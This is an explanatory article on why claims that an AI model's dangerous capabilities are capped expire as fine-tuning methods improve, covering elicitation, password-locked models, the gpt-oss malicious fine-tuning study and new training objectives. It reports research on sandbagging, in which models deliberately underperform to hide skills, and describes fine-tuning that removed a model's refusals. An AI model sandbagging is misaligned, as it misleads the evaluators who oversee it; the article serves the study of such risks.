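# New fine-tuning techniques and the expiry of upper-bound claims about AI models

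## What a fine-tuning upper bound claims, and why it has a date

A fine-tuning upper bound is a claim that nobody within a stated group could bring an AI model above a stated level of a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer systems. To support the claim, the model's developer trains a copy towards that capability before release, measures how far the copy gets, and argues that outsiders could not get further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of this kind that contributed to OpenAI's decision to release its gpt-oss models.

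### Training and release

A language model acquires its abilities in stages. In the first, pre-training, a developer runs an enormous collection of text through a network of artificial neurons and adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, called weights or parameters. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and produces a base model. All later training, by the developer or anyone else, is post-training. Fine-tuning is post-training on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, called demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own attempts, and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score.

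The same report finds that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more pre-training. This shift affects any limit set on an existing model's capabilities because better post-training methods, unlike better pre-training methods, can often be applied directly to the model's existing weights.

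Who can apply a fine-tuning technique to a model depends on how the developer releases the model. A hosted model stays on the developer's computers, and users reach it over the internet. An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download, run and retrain. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of the hosted GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It can't do the same for the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than 3 million times a month, because nobody can recall the copies. Users of open weights can also switch off any external filter, and they can undo the safeguards inside the model with enough fine-tuning and data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI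 Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires studying it under malicious fine-tuning.

### Thresholds, scores and the inability argument

An upper-bound claim places a model's capability below a stated threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, defines a capability threshold as a level at which access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with the tools they already have. If a model reaches that level, its developer must add safeguards. Evaluators cannot test the harm itself, so they choose proxy tasks that are safe to run and that they expect to track the real skill. In the cybersecurity template from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), the proxies are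 capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a string hidden in a target system. The threshold is the point where a person without technical expertise, helped by the model, performs like a cybersecurity apprentice.

A score on such tasks depends on how many tries the model gets. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If every attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds on one attempt in twenty at each task therefore has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@20 of about 64%. For an attacker who can easily check whether an attempt worked, pass@20 is the relevant number. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) cites Google's Project Naptime, which gave a model new scaffolding, meaning software around the model that lets it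 use tools and work in steps. The model could then exploit 71% of a set of software vulnerabilities on the first attempt and all of them when it had several.

Evaluators use these scores in an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the dangerous capability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects early safety cases to rely on arguments of this form and later ones to abandon them, since models will eventually cross the thresholds. *Safety Cases* (2024) breaks the argument into premises. The first two are that a red team, a group of testers playing the attacker, has found the ways someone could cause unacceptable harm with the unrestricted model, and that a model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail at the real thing. The next three are that the model does fail the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning aimed at them, that fine-tuning reliably brings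 out whatever ability the model has, and that the red team is about as resourceful as the people it stands in for. The last is that the model will stay incapable throughout the deployment window, however people modify it in that time.

The last premise is easy to accept for a hosted model that its owner will retire in a year, but harder to accept for open weights, which people can keep fine-tuning indefinitely.

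### Why evaluators fine-tune: the password-locked models

It is much easier to show that a model has a skill than that it lacks one, because a single success proves the skill is there, while a failure may only mean that the testers asked badly. Getting a model to show the most it can do is called elicitation. Goemans and colleagues say it can fall short because the evaluators put in too little effort or because the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Prompting, the form of elicitation that takes the least work, can fail in both ways. Fine-tuning is a stronger method because it changes the weights until the model produces the right kind of answer.

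Researchers rarely know what hidden abilities a model has, so they usually cannot tell how much a method missed. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by training models to hide a skill whose strength was known. They trained each model on two sets of examples. When the prompt contained a password (by default the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!"), the examples showed strong answers. Otherwise, they showed the answers of a much weaker model. For coding and mathematics, the strong answers came from a seven-billion-parameter model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the weak ones came from Pythia-1B, a far smaller model. The finished model looked weak without the password. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden skill by fine-tuning, without using the password,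 and compared the result with the score that the password unlocked.

On tasks that call for a long answer, training on one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, needed a few hundred, perhaps because a single-letter answer gives the model less to learn from than a worked solution. Training on one branch of mathematics also recovered performance on the others, even when each branch had its own password.

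The failures are more instructive for anyone who wants to state a limit:

- On code critiques, where the model had to explain what was wrong with a program, fine-tuning on reference answers never reached the level that the password unlocked. When the researchers used answers from the strong model itself, it did. The weights had the skill all along, and the demonstrations were the wrong ones to bring it out.
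- When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a mediocre model for these tasks, the locked models ended up better than their teacher but often far below their own ceiling, and more demonstrations of that quality did not help. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which had used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.
- Reinforcement learning needed a starting point that was not hopeless. In one version the model made 640 attempts per round, the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64, and they repeated this for 50 rounds. That recovered most of the skill in coding and critiques. In mathematics the imitation of Pythia-1B almost never stumbled on a correct solution, so the training had little to strengthen.

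In their summary of the work, Roger and Greenblatt take it as a good reason to expect elicitation to be fairly easy when the better answer is "salient" to the model. They add that this expectation may be too optimistic, because the locked models had trained on examples of the good behaviour and a model that sandbags for its own reasons may not have.

A later exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, supports both halves of that judgment. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to work out which ones were sandbagging. Prompting was unreliable. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the tested task restored full performance in both sandbagging models, though for one of them, Oak, this was established only by an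 analysis after the game. Oak underperformed on just one set of hacking exercises, and training it on other tasks did not improve its performance there. So the method worked when the testers trained on the right task, which requires knowing which task that is. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) still describes supervised fine-tuning as the most widely adopted approach and a strong one.

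The password raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 13 percentage points, while fine-tuning on the single demonstration raised it by about 35. Some models that were hiding nothing also improved, one of them by 10 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. Fine-tuning had therefore added skill as well as revealing what was hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues state that their experiments measure only whether a method reveals what some prompt could have reached, and that further training can expand what a model is able to do. The score with the password is therefore an upper bound on hidden skill, but an outsider with the weights can exceed it through further training, and a real model has no password to compare with.

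### The claim written out

Stated loosely ("outsiders could not make this model dangerous"), an upper-bound claim is impossible to check. Its full form has several parts. Take a fixed set of weights and a fixed suite of proxy tasks. Let M(t₀) be the set of elicitation methods known at time t₀, B the budget and D the data available to the group in question. Let S(m, B, D) be the highest score that method m can reach with that budget and data. The ceiling at t₀ is then

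C(t₀) = the maximum of S(m, B, D) over all m in M(t₀),

and the claim is that C(t₀) < T, where T is the score that stands for the capability threshold.

B and D describe the group the bound covers. A bound for hobbyists with a few thousand dollars and public data implies nothing about a state, which, as Goemans and colleagues point out, may hold a private database of vulnerabilities that no evaluator has seen. The statement should also include the number of attempts, since a model can score below T at pass@1 and above it at pass@20.

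The ceiling depends on the date because M does. People publish new methods and the old ones remain available, so for any later time t₁, M(t₁) contains everything in M(t₀) and probably more. Adding methods to a set cannot lower the maximum over it, so with the same weights, compute budget and data, C(t₁) ≥ C(t₀), meaning the true ceiling can rise but not fall. Someone who downloaded a model in 2026 can still run the best 2026 recipe on it in 2028, and will use another only if it works better. The inequality is not guaranteed for a hosted model, because its owner can change or withdraw the weights.

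A new method does not necessarily raise the ceiling. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (August 2026) introduces a technique that uses about 40 paired examples to shift a model's internal activity towards the pattern it shows when answering honestly. On locked models, the technique does about as well as fine-tuning, so it enlarges M but leaves C roughly unchanged. The inequality means that enlarging M can raise C but never lower it, so any surprise about released weights will be unwelcome to whoever signed the claim.

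If a claim states the budget in money, such as "nobody with $10,000", it also covers a stronger attacker over the years, because the same sum buys more fine-tuning. If the price of computation falls by a quarter, the same money buys a third more of it. If somebody also finds a way to get the same result with half the computation, the two effects multiply and the budget goes about 2.7 times as far. Chip rents can rise for a while when supply is short, but the more efficient methods remain available.

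### Three ways to be wrong

No evaluator observes C(t₀). What a test yields is E, the best score among the methods that the testers tried, with the effort they gave them. E can only be equal to the ceiling or below it. The distance from the measured score to the ceiling at some later date therefore has two parts:

C(t₁) − E = [C(t₀) − E] + [C(t₁) − C(t₀)].

The first bracket is the performance that testers could have elicited at the time but didn't, and the second is the further gain from techniques discovered later. If a developer reports that E is below T, the upper-bound claim holds only if the two brackets add up to less than the safety margin, T − E. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* goes further and argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds at all.

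The first bracket can be large because testers may leave out a method that already exists. In the UK exercise, the searching team ran out of time to set up training on tasks that involve tools, so it missed Oak, which one demonstration would have exposed. Shah and colleagues cite the Naptime work, which raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark up to twentyfold, as a warning about new techniques. It is at least as good an example of leaving out known ones, because much of the gain came from letting the model use tools and reason step by step, and both ideas had been published well before 2024.

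The testers may also have used the right method but given it too little good training data. The locked models that learned from Llama 7B are one example, and a team that stopped at four demonstrations on MMLU would be another. To guard against both faults, Goemans and colleagues propose that elicitation should ideally continue until no known approach would predictably bring a large improvement. An outside reviewer with the test records can check whether a developer met this standard. If not, the claim may have been false when it was made, and more work at the time could have shown that.

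The standard covers only known methods, because evaluators can't test a method nobody has thought of yet. *Safety Cases* observes that chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, substantially improved models that already existed. In a case like that, the testers may have done everything right. C(t₀) was below T, so the claim was true, but a method invented after t₀ raised the capability of the same weights past the threshold. Better testing before release would not have caught this. The rest of the discussion is about this kind of failure, in which a sound bound expires.

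## A bound in practice: OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss

The fullest published example of such a bound concerns gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI released on 5 August 2025. The model has about 117 billion parameters and fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues used what they call malicious fine-tuning to make one copy as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. The relevant threshold was High, a capability level defined in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches High when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

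OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) draws two conclusions. The first is an upper-bound claim that the model did not reach High in either domain, even after strong fine-tuning. The second is a comparative claim that the release would not significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology, because on most tests at least one existing open model already came close. New fine-tuning techniques could undermine the upper-bound claim, but they affect the comparison much less because they also improve the rival models.

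### The attacker and the method

The attacker in the study has technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. The attacker lacks the expertise and computing power to train a model of this quality from scratch.

That last assumption is weaker than it looks. OpenAI says training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours on Nvidia H100s. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per processor-hour, the run would cost $4.2 million, which is within the attacker's budget. The money would not cover the experiments and data collection that precede such a run, so this attacker probably differs from a model developer more in expertise than in computing power.

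Wallace and colleagues applied further reinforcement learning to a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, using OpenAI's most effective techniques. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and scores on general science questions held up. They then trained the model for each domain separately. Because gpt-oss had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning, they expected improvements in particular skills but not a large gain in general ability.

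Using private techniques makes the test stricter. Few outsiders in August 2025 could have matched OpenAI's training methods, so the measured score may have been higher than any the assumed attacker could have achieved at the time. Nobody has measured this safety margin, and it shrinks as published methods improve.

### Biology: a bound that rests on protocol debugging

For the biology model, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned, because OpenAI had previously found that browsing raises scores in this field. The training data combined public question sets in biology and chemistry, internal sets (one built with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents), and examples of web research.

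The researchers also trained gpt-oss to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, the task on which early experiments had shown it was furthest behind human experts. They made a synthetic dataset for this by having o3, a stronger hosted model from OpenAI, insert errors into existing protocols.

The main tests compared the fine-tuned model with o3 and with people who hold relevant doctorates:

| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
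|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on the stages of a biological threat | about 20% | above experts, below o3 |
| Tacit knowledge, which people usually gain from practice | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' consensus | between the two baselines, one point above o3 |
| ProtocolQA, errors in published protocols | 42% median, 54% for the higher baseline | below both baselines and o3 |
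| TroubleshootingBench, errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for a strong individual | below experts and o3 |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3, and 3 to 5 points above the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. The specialised data contributed less, and even the synthetic errors did not bring protocol debugging to expert level. Taking the model's most common answer over many attempts did not help either.

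OpenAI had also removed hazardous material from the model's original training text and roughly halved several biology datasets. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved, to see whether an attacker could gain by putting biology text back. The two scored about the same, which is some evidence that an attacker would not gain easily from adding biology text in general. It is weaker evidence about the hazardous documents, and Wallace and colleagues list restoring those among the steps that could still raise the score.

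The table shows that the model already matches or beats individual experts on threat questions and tacit knowledge, so the case for keeping it below High depends mostly on the two protocol tests. A later technique that produced a large gain in protocol debugging would be enough to undermine the upper-bound claim, even if it did not improve the model in other areas of biology.

### Cybersecurity: little gain from 264 challenges

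OpenAI trained the cybersecurity model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges of high-school, collegiate or unclassified difficulty. The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools and could browse the web, but the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, along with five cyber ranges, which are emulated networks where an attacker must chain several steps.

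On the professional challenges, training raised the score slightly, but the gain fell within the error bars. OpenAI puts the result 3 percentage points below o3 at pass@12. On the cyber ranges, every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues report some successes with hints, but OpenAI writes that no model solved a scenario even with them.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model on successful attempts by a precursor of o3, and had it propose several next actions and choose the best. No method added more than four points or brought the model up to o3's level.

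An attacker can also keep retrying. To estimate how far that would go, Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to the scores on the professional challenges:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate of a single attempt. If α is 1, the attempts are independent and this is the standard pass@k formula. A smaller α means that repeated attempts tend to fail in the same way, so each retry adds less. The fit implies that reaching 75% would take 367 attempts. The researchers consider that feasible for a well-resourced attacker working offline, for instance by searching open-source code for flaws, but a deterrent to anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

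The estimate of 367 depends heavily on p. Solving the formula for 75% gives

k = [ln 0.25 / ln(1 − p)]^(1/α).

When p is small, doubling it roughly halves the expression in brackets, so the number of attempts falls by a factor of about 2^(1/α). With independent attempts, 367 would drop to about 184. With an illustrative α of 0.5, it would drop to about 92. A modest improvement in fine-tuning could therefore greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. However, the curve assumes that the model eventually solves every challenge. If some are beyond it, 367 is too low.

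The training helped little, partly because the original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing was also of little use, as the fine-tuned model did not try it in 74% of cases and found something helpful in 4%. Most failures occurred because the model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools, or gave up on promising approaches too early, problems that had little to do with security. Since gpt-oss had already received extensive training in such general skills, Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that specialised training added little.

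This explanation makes the result more believable for August 2025 but less reassuring for later years. If the model's general skill at carrying out long tasks limits its hacking score, any better method of teaching that skill could raise the score, even a method developed for ordinary software work that uses no hacking data.

### METR's review

Before the release, OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise the method, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR worked from an early draft of the study, a description of the training data, and records of the same procedure applied to o4-mini. A nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account. METR states that the approval process changed none of its conclusions, although it removed one reference to the confidential draft.

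OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that concerned elicitation or additional evaluations, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 business days using obtainable data. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while METR's own table adds up to eight. In total, OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations made by all the external reviewers.

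Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA. It was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so METR thought it especially important for deciding whether a model is High. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of the test that had overstated performance. It also added the synthetic protocol errors to the training data after METR asked for material closer to the test. If OpenAI kept to its own limit on scope, it spent at most a few weeks producing the data for the most important skill in the biological claim, while an attacker who has the weights can spend much longer.

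OpenAI declined a recommendation to run all the evaluations with stronger scaffolding, in which the model makes several attempts and the software selects the best. OpenAI expected little from a full rerun, perhaps rightly, but it had tested this known method only in part.

METR's main remaining concern is OpenAI's threshold for High capability in biology. OpenAI told METR that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" but shared neither the thresholds nor the reasoning behind them. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how far below the threshold the fine-tuned model falls. They know only that it generally scored below o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. The margin may be thin in biology, since METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues describe o3 as well below High, which leaves more room for later improvement.

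The review also left out some actors, and METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights, which others could develop further. METR was not asked to consider anyone with more resources than the attacker OpenAI had defined.

### The parts that belong to August 2025

The released weights are permanent, but almost everything else in the test has a date:

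| Input | In the study | What someone could use later |
|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm | OpenAI's internal reinforcement learning of mid-2025 | Published methods that equal or surpass it |
| Teacher models | o3 for protocol errors, a precursor of o3 for hacking demonstrations | Stronger models |
| Data | 264 hacking challenges and fairly small biology sets | Larger and more varied collections |
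| Scaffolds | A browser or terminal with simple selection between actions | Software that keeps track of progress and divides work between several agents |
| Comparison models | o3, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking | Newer open-weight and hosted models |

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They describe their data as relatively small and patchy, with good coverage of cryptography but no examples of zero-days (flaws in real software that its makers do not yet know about). They cite earlier work in which more elaborate scaffolds improved performance. They also note that most of their tests are harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks, and that some scores are uncertain by several points. On the hacking challenges, OpenAI goes further and calls the results likely "lower bounds" on capability.

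The demonstrations of hacking came from a precursor of o3, and o3 finished only 3 points ahead of the fine-tuned gpt-oss. A model can learn little from a teacher that is only slightly better, so the failure of this method in 2025 is weak evidence about what it could achieve with a much stronger teacher.

Reinforcement learning runs have also grown since then. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 processors for a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model. Beam's scores rose with computing power and showed no sign of a plateau. The run probably exceeded a seven-figure budget, and Beam is a different model, so this does not show that gpt-oss would improve in the same way. But it makes it risky to treat a flat result from one smaller run as a permanent limit.

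The comparison models went out of date fastest. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking were released during OpenAI's tests, too late for SecureBio to include them. OpenAI added them to its own comparison and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. It did not fine-tune them or give them the same tools, so their scores are probably too low, which makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance over them than it was.

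### Has anyone gone further?

As of early December 2026, no one outside OpenAI appears to have published a fine-tune of gpt-oss-120b with results on Cybench (a public set of professional hacking challenges), LAB-Bench (the biology benchmark that includes ProtocolQA) or SecureBio's tests. There is thus no public evidence that anyone has exceeded OpenAI's figures, or that anyone has seriously tried and failed. Someone who succeeded for malicious purposes would have little reason to publish.

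The closest outside evidence concerns the unmodified model. For Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), researchers tested gpt-oss-120b as a point of comparison for a model that Meta was about to release. It solved 11 of Cybench's 40 challenges when it had ten attempts at each. On SecureBio's tests it scored above the experts:

| SecureBio test | Human experts | Unmodified gpt-oss-120b |
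|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22% | 40.7% ± 8.3 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 48.1% ± 8.8 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | 47.4% ± 6.2 |

Meta did no malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. These figures are therefore a starting point for comparison and do not test the bound. The hacking score may also understate what the weights can do, because the model sometimes described a general strategy instead of carrying it out. Meta's researchers suspect this was a mild form of refusal. Wallace and colleagues had seen no refusals in their own hacking tests.

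One of several obstacles to a fair comparison is that outsiders who train models for security work often don't start from gpt-oss. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) reports Cybench results for Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, trained on recorded solutions by stronger models. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) covers reinforcement learning for cybersecurity on a far smaller model and uses different tests.

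Another obstacle is that evaluators run and score Cybench differently. Meta used 40 challenges and counted a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses 39 and averages three runs, and *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) uses 35 with a third scoring rule. These choices can affect the score more than the training does, since the same model can score several times higher with ten attempts (pass@10) than with one (pass@1).

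OpenAI's own design adds further difficulties. Wallace and colleagues used Cybench to decide when to stop training, so it is unsuitable as a final test of their model. They turned ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones and trained on another part of LAB-Bench. SecureBio's tests would be the best basis for comparison, but Meta lists the three in the table as private, so an outsider would need access to them. OpenAI has not released the fine-tuned weights, so nobody else can run its strongest version on a new test.

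A fair test would measure the released weights before and after fine-tuning, with the same questions, tools, time limits and number of attempts. Given the uncertainty in Meta's figures, SecureBio's tests would reliably detect only a large gain.

OpenAI's comparative claim has probably become easier to defend as newer open-weight models have appeared. Reflection AI describes Beam as an advance on earlier Western open-weight models, but it built Beam for coding, reasoning and autonomous tasks, so this is only indirect evidence about biology. But risk can rise unnoticed when each new model is judged against existing ones. Meta justified its own release partly by showing that its model was no more dangerous than gpt-oss-120b and two other open models. Wallace and colleagues had warned about this pattern, in which small increases in capability from one release to the next eventually take open-weight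 models past the High threshold.

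## New training objectives: from imitation to preferences to checked rewards

A training objective is the quantity that fine-tuning is meant to raise or lower, and it determines what kind of data can improve a model. Since 2023, two new kinds of objective have become practical for people with downloaded weights. Direct preference optimization lets them train a model on judgments about which of two answers is better, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets them train it on its own attempts, without example answers.

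### Imitation and its limit

For a prompt x and a demonstrated answer y, supervised fine-tuning minimises −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that answer. This takes little compute and is stable, but the result depends on the demonstrations. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from DeepSeek, argues that models trained to copy human reasoning are limited by the examples and cannot explore better ways to reason. The password-locked models surpassed their teacher, Llama 7B, so this limit is not absolute. But an evaluator who had only Llama 7B's demonstrations would have set the upper bound on the models' capabilities too low.

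### Direct preference optimization

Judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing a good one. Before 2023, developers usually trained models on such judgments in three stages. They fine-tuned a model on demonstrations, then trained a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The usual algorithm for the last stage, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs new answers from the model throughout training. It also needs a value model, typically about as large as the model being trained, to estimate how much reward to expect.

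Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced the last two stages with a single loss, averaged over a fixed set of answer pairs:

L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

- y_w is the preferred answer to prompt x, and y_l is the rejected one.
- π is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before this stage. Each ratio therefore measures how much more likely training has made an answer.
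- β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. A smaller β allows more drift.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between the two terms into a probability that the model ranks the pair correctly. The loss falls as that probability rises.

At the start of training both ratios are 1, so the difference is 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the difference becomes 0.14, σ becomes 0.53 and the loss falls to 0.63. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the most influence on each update.

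The reward model drops out because of some algebra. For any reward function r, the model that best trades reward against drift has a known form, and Rafailov and colleagues solved that form for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it impractical to compute. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The model's own probabilities can then replace the reward score. Training no longer needs a reward model, a value model or sampling, and is close to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a file of pairs.

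### Zephyr: a small model passes a large one

Five months later, *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) applied the method, without human annotation, to Mistral-7B, an open-weight base model with seven billion parameters. The model first imitated about 200,000 dialogues written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, then trained on preferences from GPT-4, which had scored four answers to each of 64,000 prompts. A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 Nvidia A100 processors.

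Zephyr-7B scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 rates conversations from 1 to 10. Llama2-Chat-70B, Meta's official chat model, scored 6.86 with ten times as many parameters and extensive training on human feedback. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, Llama2-Chat-70B scored slightly higher, at 92.66% to Zephyr-7B's 90.60%.

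These scores don't isolate the effect of the objective, because the two chat models started from different base models. Tunstall and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B in four ways, and this comparison is more useful:

| Training applied to Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the dialogues | 6.64 | 85.65% |
| The same, then imitation of GPT-4's top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.54% |
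| The same dialogues, then preference optimization | 7.00 | 86.07% |
| Preference optimization alone | 4.76 | 30.76% |

Imitating the top-rated answers did not help, but training on preferences between those answers and worse ones improved results on MT-Bench. The gain on AlpacaEval was within the margin of error. An evaluator who had this feedback in early 2023 and knew only how to train by imitation could have concluded that the feedback was worthless.

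The evidence concerns conversation more than dangerous skills. Zephyr remained much worse than the leading hosted models at mathematics and coding. Tunstall and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-4, when used as a judge, is biased towards models trained on its outputs.

### Checked rewards and group-relative policy optimization

Direct preference optimization trains a model on answers that someone has already collected and compared. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only tasks and an automatic check, such as the known answer to a mathematics problem, a set of tests for a program, or the hidden string in a capture-the-flag exercise. The model makes its own attempts, and each gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

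*DeepSeekMath* (2024) made this kind of training cheaper by introducing group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without PPO's value model. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same problem and compares each attempt's reward r_i with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

A_i is called the advantage. If the model makes eight attempts and two are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in the correct attempts more likely and every token in the failures less likely, in proportion to these numbers. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change the model, and many versions add a penalty for drifting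 from a reference model.

A correct attempt gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer. If only one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no signal. DAPO, a common variant that *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses, discards such groups. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail all eight about 99% of the time, so training will rarely reinforce the solution. This happened with the password-locked models in mathematics.

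### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek applied GRPO to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base without first fine-tuning it on demonstrations of reasoning. The rewards depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the output followed the required format. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total.

On AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition for school students, the model's average score on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts, the score reached 86.7%. During training the model began to write much longer answers, check its work and try other approaches. Some of the gain therefore requires extra computation each time someone uses the model. Performance also jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length.

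It is not obvious which kind of error an evaluator who missed this would have made. GRPO had been public for almost a year, so anyone who tested DeepSeek-V3-Base with imitation alone would have left out a known method. But little in the published results suggested how much GRPO could improve a model. In *DeepSeekMath*, it had raised the score on a set of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%, in a smaller model that had already learned from demonstrations. A margin based on that result would have been far too small to cover the gains in DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

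OpenAI's test of gpt-oss already included reinforcement learning, so the arrival of checked rewards cannot undermine that particular bound.

### Objectives in 2026

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit, even if one wrong step ruined an otherwise good solution. Much of the work in 2026 tries to assign credit more precisely. In self-distillation, the model makes an attempt, receives feedback on it, and then scores the attempt again with the feedback in view. Tokens that score worse the second time lose credit. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that this outperforms GRPO even without token-by-token credit, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from richer feedback. In *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026), the checked reward determines whether tokens become more or less likely, and the model's second scoring determines by how much.

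In other experiments, token-level credit has failed. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) compares ordinary GRPO with five methods that give token-level credit. GRPO reached 64.2% on AIME 2025, while the others scored between 24.2% and 33.9%. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) reports that token-level credit also failed on tasks where a model repairs software over many steps. Success on these tasks depends on a few decisions, such as which edit to submit, but token-level credit spreads the signal over many tokens that don't matter.

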